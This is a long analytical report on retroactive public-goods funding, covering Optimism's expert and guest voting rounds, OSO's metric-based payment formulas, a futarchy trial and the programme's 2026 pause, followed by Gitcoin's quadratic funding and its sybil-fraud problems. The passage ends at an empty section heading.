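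Badgeholders could also add a bonus for open-source projects, and 80% of ballots included one. To qualify, a project needed a public code repository with an open-source licence, but nobody had to prove that the published code matched the running program. Bixbite and the team behind Velodrome, an exchange, audited the 94 projects that qualified and found 20 issues. Thirteen projects had files whose licences conflicted with the main one. Five had not verified their running programs in a way that allowed a comparison with the published code, and two had not published all of their code. Optimism concluded that checking every project by hand would be impractical at scale.

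### Round 5: experts and non-experts

Round 5 returned to voting on projects. It covered the OP Stack, the software used to build Optimism's networks, and the Ethereum software it depends on. Each voter received one category of 20 to 30 projects, another way of dealing with the overload in round 3. According to Optimism's *Retro Funding Round 5*, 27 guests joined the 84 badgeholders, and votes on individual projects were private.

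Optimism wanted to know whether experts would divide the money differently. Optimism's *Retro Funding 5* explains that an algorithm measured expertise by ranking about 74,000 users of GitHub, a site where developers share code, by how closely their work was connected to the OP Stack. The guests were the highest-ranked applicants, with a median rank of 111. The same algorithm classed 29 of the badgeholders who voted as experts and the other 55, including people with no relevant activity on GitHub, as non-experts. Counting the guests, there were 56 experts.

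Optimism called the experts a treatment group and the non-experts a control group, terms normally used for randomly assigned groups, but it randomized only which category each voter judged. Developers who scored highly may have voted differently because they understood the software better, used it every day, knew the people who wrote it or thought code deserved more money than other work, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

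Cervone's *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)* shows that experts voted differently from non-experts. It measures how much each voter varied their amounts using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the amounts divided by their mean. A voter who gives every project the same amount scores 0. Of the 36 voters who scored below 0.5, 21 were non-experts, and of the 22 who scored above 1, 17 were experts. The experts agreed fairly well on which projects were best but disagreed about how much they deserved. Non-experts agreed less about the best projects and gave them more similar amounts.

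Go-ethereum, the most widely used program for running Ethereum, received the largest award, 235,000 OP. If only experts had voted, it would have received 146,000 OP more, an increase of about 60%. The difference was smallest in research and development. Cervone had expected a few breakthroughs to dominate that category, but its rewards were the most evenly spread of the three categories, and he suspected that even experts had trouble telling its projects apart.

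Optimism then showed people two allocations without saying who had made them and asked which was more accurate. *Citizenship learnings 2024*, published by Optimism, reports that 70% preferred the experts' version. But only 28 people responded, and 13 of them were guests, who may have recognised their own group's preferences or simply shared them. If all 13 chose the experts' allocation, fewer than half of the other 15 respondents did. The poll's description is also unclear because it first presents the choice as between guests and badgeholders, although 29 of the badgeholders were also experts.

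GovXS had also warned during the voting that the rule was not strategyproof, so ballots might not show what voters really thought. An expert who gave one project a very large share may have believed it was worth that much, or may have been trying to pull up the median.

### Why splitting an application paid

Round 5 had the flattest rewards of any round so far. The median project received 93,000 OP, and the lowest received 37,000 OP, which exceeded the rewards of 70% of projects in round 4. This largely reflected how people voted. Four in five voters gave something to every project in their category, and only 26% gave any single project more than 12.5%.

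When nearly every application earns a decent sum, teams can get more by submitting several. Nethermind, which makes software for running Ethereum, received 438,000 OP for two applications. The networking project libp2p received 384,000 for four, and Upnode received 285,000 for three. Each total exceeded the round's largest award for a single application, which was 235,000 OP. The four libp2p applications averaged 96,000, close to the median for the round. All three teams received more than in round 3, while Protocol Guild, go-ethereum and Solidity each received less than half of their round 3 awards.

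In a reply to readers of its review of the programme, OSO explained how voters' habits produce this result. Many voters give 1% or 2% to any project that has done something useful and are reluctant to give more than 10% to anything. A small project then gets a median of 1% or 2%, and a large one perhaps 3% to 5%. A large project that splits into five applications can expect 5% to 10% in total. OSO estimated these percentages from memory, but the awards fit the pattern.

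The three teams may not have been gaming the vote. A team may have several separate products, and voters may find a narrow application easier to understand. But voters could not tell an honest division from a strategic one, and the rule rewarded both. A limit of one application per team would be unfair to organisations that do many different things. Round 4's method was less exposed to this problem, because on a linear metric two halves of a project add up to the same total as the whole. The problem returns with logarithmic metrics. A project with 10,000 transactions scores 4 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, but two projects with 5,000 each score a total of 7.4.

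### Round 6: guests chosen by lot

Round 6 rewarded work on Optimism's own governance, including voting tools, councils and data analysis. Optimism wanted ordinary community members to vote alongside the badgeholders. It first invited a random selection of its social media followers, but only 2% accepted. One forum user said they would have taken such a message for a scam. Optimism then asked for volunteers, got more than 200 in two days and randomly selected 76 of them. These guest voters were therefore a random sample of people keen to take part, and 26% of them worked for organisations that had already received Optimism's rewards. Optimism concluded that the guests were not very different from its badgeholders.

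Optimism's *Retro Funding Round 6* reports that 78 of 102 badgeholders and 60 of 76 guests voted. Cervone (2024), in *Opening up the ballot box (RF6 edition)*, found that the two groups wanted very different budgets for the three categories and disagreed about many projects, mostly in the leadership category. There, badgeholders gave more to the main councils and guests gave more to other efforts. Their preferences in the other two categories were broadly similar.

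The badgeholders were now the insiders. They knew the councils' work firsthand, but they were also more likely to have a stake in it. Voters in round 6 declared 79 conflicts of interest in 4,170 project votes, about three times the rate in round 5.

Another blind poll asked which group's allocation was more accurate. Badgeholders and employees of the Optimism Foundation preferred the badgeholders' version. The leading delegates, who vote in the Token House on behalf of token holders, preferred the guests'. Optimism nevertheless reported, as a key insight from rounds 5 and 6, that expertise and familiarity led to more accurate allocations. The second poll doesn't support that claim, because the answer depended on which group Optimism asked.

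Badgeholders could also reduce the weight of guests' votes after seeing the preliminary results, in case outsiders had captured the round. Citizens' House's *Retro Funding Round 6* (2024) records that 28 of the 48 badgeholders who voted chose to count guests' votes in full, while nine wanted a guest's vote to count for a tenth of a badgeholder's. The median answer set the weight, so guests' votes counted in full.

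### The default curve

Individual voters divided funds much less evenly among projects in round 6. Only one voter's ballot had a coefficient of variation below 0.5, compared with 35 or 36 in round 5. The share of voters who gave something to every project in their category fell from 80% to 12%, and the share who gave more than 12.5% to a single project rose from 26% to over half.

The voting software may have caused some of this change. In both rounds, voters first rated each project's impact and then chose a curve that turned the ratings into percentages, which they could adjust by hand. In round 6, the default was a steep Pareto curve, which gives a few projects most of the money. A voter who accepted it would have given the best project many times as much as the average one without deciding that it deserved that much.

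Cervone thought that voters had also learned from round 5's flat results and had stronger opinions about governance than about technical work. Optimism could have separated these causes by giving half the voters a different default, but all voters had the same one.

The final rewards changed much less than the ballots did. A project at the threshold of the top tenth received about 2.5 times the median reward, a steeper ratio than in round 5 but well below the nine to one in round 4. Disagreement among voters helps explain this, because voters who see large differences between projects can still produce a flat result if they disagree about which projects are best. Suppose three voters each give 60% to a different favourite and 20% to each of the other two projects. Every ballot is steep, but each project's median vote is 20%, so each receives a third of the money.

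### Are people good at ranking and bad at amounts?

OSO drew on rounds 2 to 5 for its claim that people rank projects better than they price them. The best support comes from the experts in round 5, who agreed on the top projects but gave them very different amounts. But the non-experts in that round agreed less about which projects were best, and in round 6 there was little consensus about the top or the bottom. People seem to rank projects well when they know them well. This is a weaker claim than OSO's, and it gives less reason to rely on rankings from a general electorate.

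The voting system altered the amounts voters had in mind, which also weakens the case that people are bad at judging amounts. *Joan's RPGF6 Reflections* describes how this happened to badgeholders, including Joan. Voters chose a budget for the round, a share for each category and a percentage for each project. Someone who wanted a round of 2 million OP, with half for the category and 10% of that for one project, intended the project to get 100,000 OP. If the other voters settled on a round of 1 million and gave the category 10%, the same vote would support an award of only 10,000. Joan proposed instead taking the median of the amounts voters intended and scaling the results to the final budget.

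A proper test would have the same people rank a set of projects and assign each an amount, then do both again later to see which answers were more stable. In these rounds, Optimism neither gave the same people both tasks nor repeated them. Voters in round 5 scored projects one at a time, and Joan found it hard to judge impact that way before looking at all the projects. Some voters prepared their ballots with Pairwise, the tool that shows two projects at once, and many of them cast steeper ballots than other voters. Cervone pointed out that the tool may have sharpened their opinions or attracted people who already had sharp ones.

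When OSO published its conclusions, a reader asked for the data behind them. Cervone said he did not have the raw survey results, but offered screenshots and his notes. Outsiders cannot check the ballots from rounds 5 and 6 either, because Optimism kept the votes private to protect voters, although OSO published its code.

OSO had a stake in these rounds. Cervone, one of its founders, wrote the ballot analyses for all three. OSO led the work on round 4's metrics, helped develop the measure of expertise in round 5 and received money in round 6. Its reports and data analysis received 88,000 OP, the largest award of that round. The data system underneath them received 36,000, though Cervone considered it a much larger effort. He disclosed all this and used it to argue that voters reward visible work too generously. He proposed learning how to measure impact, which is the service OSO provides.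 He may well be right, but evidence from people who do not provide that service would be more convincing.

### Voters who were told not to talk

Round 5's results may also understate what non-experts could do. Optimism told the experts not to interact with them, to keep the two groups' votes separate. *Joan's RPGF5 Reflections*, written by a non-expert voter, describes discussion channels that were almost entirely silent. A handful of voters attended a call about the budget. In a reply to OSO's review, one citizen objected that you cannot give people power, tell them not to talk to the experts and then decide they are not up to the task.

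Separating the groups was reasonable for finding out how they differed, but less useful for deciding who should vote in future, because a real electorate could consult experts and still make the final decision. Joan's experience in round 6 suggests that consultation can matter. Debate picked up in the last week of voting, and she substantially changed her allocations because of what she learned. One subject of debate was the Security Council, which had received undisclosed payments from the Optimism Foundation. Joan gave it nothing because voters could not work out its profit without knowing the amount.

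An experiment Optimism ran before round 4 gave better evidence on the effects of discussion. Optimism invited 50 randomly chosen badgeholders to debate whether rewards should be reduced for projects with other income, and 24 attended both 90-minute sessions. Their ratings of their own knowledge rose from 4.96 to 5.83 on a seven-point scale, and their trust in other badgeholders' opinions rose from 4.43 to 5.13. But when Optimism compared them with badgeholders who had not taken part, and adjusted for the fact that keener people had accepted the invitation, the differences were not statistically significant.

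The participants moved clearly towards agreement on only one of four kinds of income: revenue, which 11 wanted to deduct at first and 5 at the end. On investors' money, a 14 to 10 majority for deducting it became a 13 to 11 majority against, so the group remained about as divided as before. Several participants said they had learned a lot without changing their minds. More discussion in round 5 might therefore have helped non-experts understand go-ethereum, but it probably would not have settled how much core software deserves compared with other work.

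### Five judges put prices on 18 projects

In a smaller trial outside the blockchain world, judges gave amounts directly. In 2023, the blog Astral Codex Ten and the prediction-market company Manifold tested a market in impact certificates, close to the one Christiano had proposed. Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects, most of them related to forecasting. About six months later, five judges valued each project, and the organisers offered to buy the certificates at the median valuation.

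Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results* describes a wide disagreement over Devansh Mehta's project to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India. One judge valued it at $50,000, more than twice what the other judges assigned to all 18 projects combined. The median of the five judges' valuations was $1,000, but the mean would have been at least $10,000.

Part of the disagreement was about what the judges were supposed to value. In the discussion Astral Codex Ten published afterwards, the judge who had chosen $50,000 said he looked at what a result was worth and ignored what it would have cost to produce, which was also why he had valued many projects at $0. He gave Mehta's project a 5% to 10% chance of being worth more than $1 million. Austin Chen, one of the organisers, had called $50,000 crazy for design sketches and some supporting code. After hearing this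 explanation, he found a 5% chance of $1 million fairly reasonable, but objected that the valuation still depended on future success.

The judges agreed more closely on the value of a rationality course at the University of Maryland, which had attracted 60 students when its teacher expected about 10. Most of them valued it at between $5,000 and $10,000. The blog's author, who was also a judge, calculated a value of $100,000 based on how many students might later give to charity or take up useful careers, but he distrusted the assumptions and lowered the figure. Nobody yet knew what the students would do, so the judges were still making predictions, as they were with Mehta's project. The trial is therefore weak evidence on whether people can agree on the value of finished work.

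The organisers recognised this problem and let Mehta and his main investor either take the $1,000 or wait until the project had finished and accept a new valuation of between $0 and $10,000.

A larger market followed in 2024. *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024* lists more than 50 proposals and five potential buyers, including funds for animal welfare and for reducing long-term risks. With several potential buyers, an unusual project no longer depended on the opinion of the middle member of a single panel.

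## Optimism 2025 to 2026: payment by algorithm and the pause of the programme

In 2025 Optimism went beyond the metric voting of round 4 and asked badgeholders to choose between evaluation algorithms, which are published formulas that turn data into monthly payments. According to *The Evolution of Retro Funding in 2025*, Optimism set aside up to 8 million OP each for applications and for developer tools, such as compilers and debuggers. It divided each budget into six equal monthly payments of about 1.3 million OP, for work from February to July. *Season 7: Retro Funding Missions* says the scope was narrow because the programme had to perfect its measurement of these contributions before adding others.

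Open Source Observer (OSO) wrote all the formulas. Under Optimism's *Retro Funding Season 7 Governance Process*, only teams that had built metrics for round 4 could propose a formula, and OSO was the only one that qualified.

### From transactions to payments

According to *S7: Onchain Builders* by Open Source Observer (OSO), an application qualified if it had at least 1,000 successful transactions from at least 420 addresses on at least 10 different days in the previous 180. OSO called these thresholds somewhat arbitrary.

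It then collected four figures for each application: transactions, fees, users and total value locked (TVL), the dollar value of the assets people have deposited in it. To avoid counting one person more than once, it counted users by their accounts on the social network Farcaster. A transaction often runs through several programs, so the program that received it first got half the credit and the others shared the rest.

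OSO then calculated three scores from each figure. Adoption is the current month's value, growth is the increase from the previous month (or zero if the figure fell), and retention is the smaller of the two months' values. An application that goes from 10,000 transactions to 15,000 therefore scores 15,000 for adoption, 5,000 for growth and 10,000 for retention. One that falls from 15,000 to 10,000 scores 10,000 for adoption, 0 for growth and 10,000 for retention.

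Four figures seen in three ways make twelve numbers. OSO rescaled each so that the lowest project had 0 and the highest had 1, multiplied it by a weight, and combined the results with a quadratic mean:

Sₚ = √( (1/k) Σⱼ (wⱼ xₚⱼ)² )

Here xₚⱼ is project p's rescaled score on number j, wⱼ is the weight of that number, and k is how many numbers apply to the project. The three TVL numbers don't apply to an application that holds no deposits. Each project then received a share of the month's pool in proportion to its score, within any upper and lower limits set by the Optimism Foundation.

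The quadratic mean favours "spiky" projects that do well on only one measure, although OSO's documentation describes it as mildly penalising them. With equal weights, a project that scores 1 and 0 on two measures gets 0.71, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.5.

### The same data, a different winner

Suppose a round counts only transactions, and two applications, Steady and Rising, share 100,000 OP. On every measure, one of them has the highest value and some other project has the lowest, zero. The weights below are invented.

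| | Steady | Rising |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions last month | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Transactions this month | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Adoption, rescaled | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Growth, rescaled | 0 | 1.0 |
| Retention, rescaled | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Payment if retention has weight 0.6 and the others 0.2 | 69,000 OP | 31,000 OP |
| Payment if growth has weight 0.6 and the others 0.2 | 31,000 OP | 69,000 OP |

With the first set of weights, Steady's weighted scores are 0.2, 0 and 0.6, which combine to 0.37. Rising's are 0.16, 0.2 and 0.12, which combine to 0.16. The second set almost exactly swaps the two results. The data and arithmetic are correct in both cases, so choosing between the sets of weights means deciding whether to reward a service that lasts or encourage one that is catching on.

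OSO's three real formulas for applications differed in much the same way. Superscale emphasised adoption, Acceleratooor growth and Goldilocks retention. In a trial run on earlier data, the lending service Aave came second under Superscale and Zora, a platform for digital media, came fifth. Under Goldilocks, Zora came second and Aave third. Under Acceleratooor, Aave came first and Zora was outside the top five. Goldilocks also weighted the four metrics more evenly than the other two formulas did, so the time comparison was not the only cause of the different rankings.

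### Passing credit from applications to tools

A debugger has no transactions of its own, so Open Source Observer (OSO) traced its value through the applications that benefit from it. OSO's *S7: Developer Tooling* describes a graph that links applications, developers and tools.

Each application, tool and developer in the graph started with some credit. An application's credit depended on its transactions, fees and users, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the largest applications did not dominate. A tool's credit depended on its number of published packages and its popularity on GitHub, and a developer's credit depended on the applications they worked on.

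OSO then drew the links. An application pointed to the tools its code depended on and to the developers who wrote that code. Those developers pointed to the tools they had contributed to, discussed or marked as favourites. An algorithm called EigenTrust passed credit along the links again and again until the totals stopped changing. In outline, the final credit tⱼ of tool j satisfies

tⱼ = α pⱼ + (1 − α) Σᵢ cᵢⱼ tᵢ

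where pⱼ is its starting credit, cᵢⱼ is the fraction of i's credit that i passes to j, and α sets how much the starting credit matters. Take an application with 60% of the credit that depends equally on a library and a debugger, and another with 40% that depends only on the library. Passing their credit on once gives the library 70% and the debugger 30%.

OSO ran this process once for code dependencies and once for developers' activity, then added the two results using another set of weights. A tool could receive money only if at least three qualifying applications depended on it or at least ten developers of qualifying applications had engaged with it.

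Here, too, the three formulas favoured different tools. Arcturus favoured those that many applications depended on, Canopus those with busy developer communities, and Bellatrix those with recent activity and those written in the programming language Rust.

The graph's design prevented some obvious forms of gaming. If an application used five packages from one tool, OSO normally counted a single link, so a team could not gain links by splitting its code into more packages. OSO also ignored a team's use of its own tools. But having more packages still raised a tool's starting credit, which had a relatively large influence in Arcturus. Stars and forks on GitHub (bookmarks and copies of a project) also raised it, and fake accounts can produce both. The logarithmic scale limited the gain. OSO said it could penalise spam but had not yet built a way to do so.

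### The vote on formulas

Badgeholders voted on the formulas from 27 February to 6 March 2025, and could approve as many as they liked. For applications, Cervone's *Retro Funding S7 – Onchain Builders* records 53 approvals for Goldilocks, 36 for Superscale and 16 for Acceleratooor. For tools, Cervone's *Retro Funding S7 – Dev Tooling* records 51 for Arcturus, 45 for Canopus and 13 for Bellatrix. Judging by the turnout figures, about 91 people voted on the formulas for applications and about 95 on those for tools. Arcturus beat Canopus by only six approvals, although the two formulas had ranked different tools first in the trial run.

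Both ballots listed the top five projects under each formula. Optimism's *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* reports that badgeholders struggled to understand the technical and philosophical trade-offs, and that many chose the formula under which their favourite projects did best. Optimism concluded that voting on algorithms was too abstract and had recreated many of the drawbacks of voting on projects. Yet one voter, in the forum thread *Retro Funding S7 – Dev Tooling – Eval Algos*, worried about having too little information about project results, because projects were still signing up and nobody could see how a formula would reward the actual candidates.

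As in round 4, looking at the winners could also help voters spot a bad formula. Optimism's account does not distinguish voters who did this from those who wanted to help their friends.

The vote also settled less than it appeared to, because OSO kept changing the weights, definitions and metrics during the season in response to feedback. In *Enhancing the Goldilocks Algorithm for Optimism Retro-Funding*, thechriscen argued that the winning formula overlooked promising newcomers, and proposed changes. Builders wanted stability because they could not plan around a formula that might change sharply.

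For the next season, Optimism dropped the vote on algorithms. OSO continued to maintain the formulas, with oversight from the Optimism Foundation, and citizens still voted on each programme's budget and scope. They could refuse to fund a programme if they disliked its results, but a citizen who thought growth deserved more weight could press for that only by threatening the income of every project in the round. OSO and the Foundation now chose the weights, and so decided what to value. In the discussion of *Retro Funding Season 7 Governance Process*, OSO's data lead said it had no desire to be the sole provider, and Optimism hoped to let other organisations compete later. Optimism also saw promise in asking builders to rank the tools they depend on.

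### What the formulas rewarded and missed

Cervone's *Part 2: Analyzing the impact of Retro Funding Season 7* reports that 200 of 325 applications had been paid a total of 6.6 million OP by 1 July 2025. The median project received 9,000 OP and the largest recipient 330,000. Forty-eight financial applications, each with at least $1 million in deposits, received 52% of the money.

Between January and June, deposits in the projects that had applied grew by $800 million, or 21%. Uniswap and Morpho together brought in more than $1 billion, and without them the funded projects' deposits fell by $235 million. Cervone's interviews give further reason to doubt that the rewards caused the growth. Younger teams said the money helped them hire people and keep going, but mature projects such as Morpho did not change their plans because of it. Some of the growth also probably came from deposits that moved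 from unfunded projects on the same networks. The fees generated by funded projects halved, partly because of a fall across the whole Superchain. Cervone made no causal claim, and proposed that Optimism fund a random half of the borderline projects in future and compare them with the rest.

Neither Cervone nor Optimism reports a confirmed case of a project faking activity to earn these rewards. This is only mildly reassuring, because Optimism also says that measuring the quality of transactions remains an unsolved research problem. Projects had an incentive to fake activity, and some younger teams told Cervone that they used the metrics to decide what to build. Mature projects often spent their OP on incentives for users or on attracting deposits, and more deposits could raise the next month's payment. Optimism wanted deposits to grow, so this was partly what it had paid for, but users who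 deposit money to earn a bonus may withdraw it when the bonus ends.

A formula based on growth would have been easier to exploit. An application could earn a growth score every second month by swinging between 10,000 and 15,000 transactions, while one that stayed at 15,000 would earn none. Goldilocks gave more weight to retention, so such swings lowered an application's score.

The data also missed real work. OSO at first undercounted services that bundle many users' actions into a single transaction, but corrected this during the season. Its graph of tools left out work in private repositories and code that developers had copied instead of importing as a package. A developer who made one contribution to a tool in a month counted as much as one who made a hundred.

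The scope of the two programmes caused larger omissions. Teachers, translators and community organisers, whom badgeholders could reward in 2023, were not eligible for either one. In reply to Optimism's announcement for the next season, one newcomer asked whether there would still be room for design, storytelling and education. Another builder wanted support for governance software that does not need large deposits or many transactions.

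### Forecasters against the Grants Council

While the formulas paid for past results, Optimism tested futarchy as a new way to choose grants for future work. In futarchy, people trade on forecasts of what each option would achieve, and the options with the best forecasts are chosen. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes a contest between such a market and the Grants Council, an elected committee that normally reviews applications. Each chose five projects from the same list of 22 to receive 100,000 OP apiece.

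Forecasters traded with play money on how much each project's TVL would rise if it received a grant. The change in TVL was measured in dollars on the main Superchain networks between 20 March and 12 June 2025, using seven-day averages. After removing 4,122 suspected bots, the organisers had 430 forecasters, nearly nine in ten of them new to Optimism's governance.

Both methods chose Rocket Pool and SuperForm. The market's other three choices were Balancer & Beets, Avantis and Polynomial, and the council's were Extra Finance, Gyroscope and Reservoir. The market's picks gained about $32.5 million more in total, mainly because of Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point behind fifth place. Had it come fifth, it would have been on both lists and not affected the difference. The market's picks included the two biggest gainers but also the worst performer of all the projects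 selected, while the council's picks performed closer to the middle.

The forecasts were much too high. The market's forecasts for its five picks add up to about $239 million, but a Grants Council member who replied to the findings put the actual gain at about $31 million. Rocket Pool, which the market ranked first and the council second, stayed at zero. It apparently planned to encourage deposits of its token in other programs, and the measure did not credit those deposits to Rocket Pool. Optimism suspected that play money had inflated the forecasts because nobody lost anything by being wrong. Participating projects also had a reason to push up their own numbers.

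The council member thought the comparison was unfair because the council is good at examining detailed plans but had received little more than a list of names. The member had left some voting slots blank. Choosing projects at random, in the member's view, would have made a better control. The Foundation replied that it had advised the council to run its usual application process, and that the council had decided how to proceed.

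Even if the market picked projects that grew, the grants may not have caused the growth. A follow-up to Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared projects just above and below the market's cut-off. The fifth and sixth projects had almost identical forecasts, but only the fifth received a grant. The grants seemed to increase TVL, but the effect was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for each project's earlier growth. With only five funded projects, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

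### Smaller budgets, then none

In July 2025 the proposed budget for retroactive funding fell from 87 million OP over two seasons in a first draft to 20 million for one season in a revised version, according to *Optimism Gov Summary*. Optimism's *S7 ROI Summary & Learnings* then reported that the programme's return on investment was unclear, partly because its effects could not be reduced to a single number. The next season's budgets were 3.65 million OP for tools and 1.35 million for applications, together less than a third of the 16 million available the season before.

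On 8 January 2026 Optimism announced that it would pause the programme for at least 12 months. Optimism's *Season 9: From Experiment to Organization* (2026) said that about 775 million OP was still reserved for the programme and warned that the Foundation might propose using some or all of it for something else. Optimism wanted to concentrate on business customers and on the OP Stack, which it called its core public good. It had also concluded that coordinating many separate teams was inefficient and did not make Optimism more decentralised "where it matters". Voters would no longer direct spending, but would hold OP Labs, the company that develops the software, to account, with vetoes over how it used the money.

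The Optimism Foundation's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) also ended other "community-led" grant experiments. GFX Labs, a firm that votes on behalf of token holders, objected to that description, arguing that the Foundation had always led the Token House's grants and had kept changing their goals. During a 12 million OP programme in 2024, the Foundation had even changed who was eligible while applications were under way. GFX Labs still agreed with pausing retroactive funding.

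The pause is weak evidence against the method. Optimism was also ending grants that a committee awarded in advance, so it had not rejected payment for results in favour of that approach. A sponsor can also lose interest in public goods or run short of money, however well it identifies the good ones. Optimism's finances were worsening. Inabinet (2026), in *Optimism's Ugly Year*, reports that Optimism's token, OP, had lost 97% of its value since March 2024, and that Base, a network run by the exchange Coinbase, was supplying 97% of the money for the Superchain's public goods fund. Base announced in February 2026, after the pause, that it would stop using the OP Stack, so its departure could explain the decision only if Optimism had expected it.

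Changing priorities only partly explain the pause. The Foundation had already cut the budget because it could not show what the money achieved. In its July 2026 *Council Dissolution Proposal*, it attributed the pause to a cost-benefit analysis similar to the one behind its plan to close the Grants Council. Nobody could have distinguished a good programme from a poor one using the available data, because Optimism never withheld rewards from a comparable group of projects.

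By then the Optimism Foundation had also paused the Citizens' House. Its *Governance Update #12*, published in June 2026, gave no date for the chamber's return. The chamber now represented networks, applications and users, and the Foundation said their participation was low and falling. It suggested that these groups had less need for a vote because business customers could decline software upgrades or run the software themselves. One critic replied that Optimism had gone from the most innovative community-run organisation in the field to "officially killing" it. Another asked what would now stop the largest token holders from gradually taking control.

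The following month, delegates voted on whether to dissolve the Grants Council, and the Citizens' House had no say. L2BEAT, a research group that tracks networks built on Ethereum, abstained. It thought replacing community involvement with central control went against the spirit of decentralised governance, but that a council could not function without the Foundation's support.

Later in 2026 Optimism moved a different reserve, 546.9 million OP meant for giveaways to users, into a fund that the Foundation controls. The Defiant's *Optimism Redirects $49.7 Million Airdrop Reserve After Late Deciding Vote* reports that the deciding vote came from Test in Prod, a development team that says the Optimism community funds all of its work. At the price that headline implies, the 775 million OP reserved for retroactive funding would be worth about $70 million. After critics asked for more accountability,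 the Foundation promised in *Re-designating the User Airdrop Allocation as the Strategic Ecosystem Fund* to publish yearly totals, but it kept the terms of individual deals private, saying that publishing them would weaken its negotiating position.

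## Gitcoin: quadratic funding, fake accounts and coordinated donors

Optimism chose who could vote on its rewards. Gitcoin, a platform that has raised money for Ethereum's free software since 2019, let any donor take part and used quadratic funding to calculate how much a sponsor should add. The first round combined $13,000 from 200 donors with a $25,000 matching pool, according to *Social contract of the gitcoin public goods treasury* (2026), a history its author drafted with the AI model Claude and asked colleagues to correct. In round 9, more than 12,000 people gave over $1.3 million, and Gitcoin added a $500,000 pool.

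### Why the formula squares a sum of square roots

The formula comes from Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. If donor i gives cᵢ to a project, the project receives

F = (Σᵢ √cᵢ)²

The donors supply Σᵢ cᵢ of a project's funding, and the sponsor supplies the rest as a match. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots of their donations add up to 100, so the project receives 100², or $10,000, of which $9,900 is match. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, so the project receives 10², or $100, and there is no match.

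The squaring makes up for free-riding. With ordinary donations, people stop giving when another dollar would bring them less than a dollar's worth of benefit. If 100 people benefit equally, that last dollar is worth $100 to the group, so the project ends up with far too little. Under the quadratic formula, an extra dollar from donor i raises the project's total by S/√cᵢ, where cᵢ is the donor's contribution and S is the sum of the square roots of all contributions. For each of the hundred people who gave $1, that is about $100, which compensates them for receiving only a hundredth of the benefit.

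The same reasoning works for unequal donors. Let Vᵢ′ be the benefit donor i gets from one more dollar of funding. The donor stops giving when Vᵢ′ × S/√cᵢ = 1, that is, when Vᵢ′ = √cᵢ/S. These benefits add up to 1 across all donors, so the last dollar of funding is worth one dollar to everyone combined. Economists call that level of funding efficient.

The proof assumes that donors know what a project is worth to them, care only about their own benefit and act alone. Many people who give to free software also want to help its other users, so several donors count the same benefit and the project can receive too much. Buterin and colleagues also assume that each extra dollar does less good than the one before, which is wrong for infrastructure that is useless until it is complete. "Worth" here means willingness to pay, so a rich donor's wishes can outweigh a poor donor's. The paper sets this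 problem aside by assuming that money is already distributed fairly.

Quadratic funding also assumes that the sponsor pays whatever match the formula produces and can tell one person from another. These two assumptions caused most of Gitcoin's difficulties.

### A fixed pool and a hundred fake accounts

Because sponsors have limited budgets, Buterin and colleagues also give a version in which the sponsor pays only a fraction α of the full match and sets α to fit the budget. Every project then gets too little by roughly the same factor, in that the last dollar given to each is worth about 1/α dollars. They argue that this is close to the best way to divide a limited pool, at least among projects with many small donors.

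A fixed pool also means that a larger match for one project leaves less for the others. Suppose three projects each raise $100 and share a matching pool of $5,400. Project C's only donor is its owner, who first gives the $100 from one account and then splits the same $100 among 100 fake accounts.

| Project | Full match | Share of pool, honest donors | Share of pool after C's owner splits |
|---|---|---|---|
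| A: 100 donors of $1 | $9,900 | $4,950 | $2,583 |
| B: 10 donors of $10 | $900 | $450 | $235 |
| C: one donor of $100 | $0, or $9,900 after the split | $0 | $2,583 |

C's owner gets the $100 back, since it was donated to the owner's own project, and also takes nearly half the matching pool, which would otherwise have gone to A and B. The sponsor's budget limits the sponsor's loss but doesn't protect the honest projects.

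Buterin and colleagues calculated that a fraudster needs more than 1/α identities to make a profit, or more than ten if α is 0.1. That calculation omits the part of their formula that passes on the donations. With that part included, two identities are enough if they cost nothing. The paper is still right that, without reasonable control of fraud, the scheme would hand money to the first fraudster who came along.

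Gitcoin's *Defending Quadratic Funding In Grants Round 10 And Beyond* describes a sharp rise in sybil attacks in round 9 and warns that owners could also split one project into several. The formula alone does not reward splitting, because if the same donors divide the same money between two halves of a project, each half gets half of what the whole project would have received. Splitting brings in more money when donors give each new listing a full donation, or when the organiser caps the match per project, as Gitcoin began to do in round 12.

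### How many donors were fake?

Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report* counts the donors Gitcoin identified as likely sybils and excluded from matching in five rounds between September 2021 and September 2022.

| Round | Donors | Excluded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 16,597 | 853 | 5.1% |
| 12 | 27,260 | 8,100 | 29.7% |
| 13 | 16,651 | 2,071 | 12.4% |
| 14 | 44,736 | 16,073 | 35.9% |
| 15 | 39,758 | 9,176 | 23.1% |

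The shares rose and fell partly because the detection process was stricter in some rounds than in others. To measure this, Gitcoin's fraud team had people judge a sample of accounts, used the results to estimate the total number of sybils, and compared that estimate with the number of accounts flagged. Gitcoin reported that the number flagged was 83% of the estimate in round 11, 170% in round 12 and 84% in round 13.

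For round 11, Lessa Bernardineli (2021) estimated that 6.4% of users were sybils (plausible range 3.6% to 9.3%) and that fraud cost only 0.61% of the funding. For round 12, *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* puts the share of sybils at 16.4% or 26.3%, depending on whether the estimate includes accounts that Gitcoin had already excluded.

In round 14, the process flagged many more accounts than human judges would have. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* estimates that there were 9,916 sybils, give or take about 1,300, but Gitcoin flagged 16,073 accounts, which had made 26.9% of the contributions. Even if the process caught every sybil, it also flagged about 6,200 people whom human judges would have passed, or more than one in six honest donors. Any sybil it missed would push that number higher. The human judges may also have been wrong, since nobody had a list of the actual sybils.

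Many of the people behind the flagged accounts probably wanted free tokens rather than money from the matching pool. Blockchain projects sometimes give tokens to their early supporters, and people open extra accounts and make tiny donations in the hope of qualifying, a practice known as airdrop farming. Gitcoin attributed a very large part of round 14's sybils to it. These donations still distort the match, because the formula treats them the same as donations meant to support a project.

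### What the machine learning did

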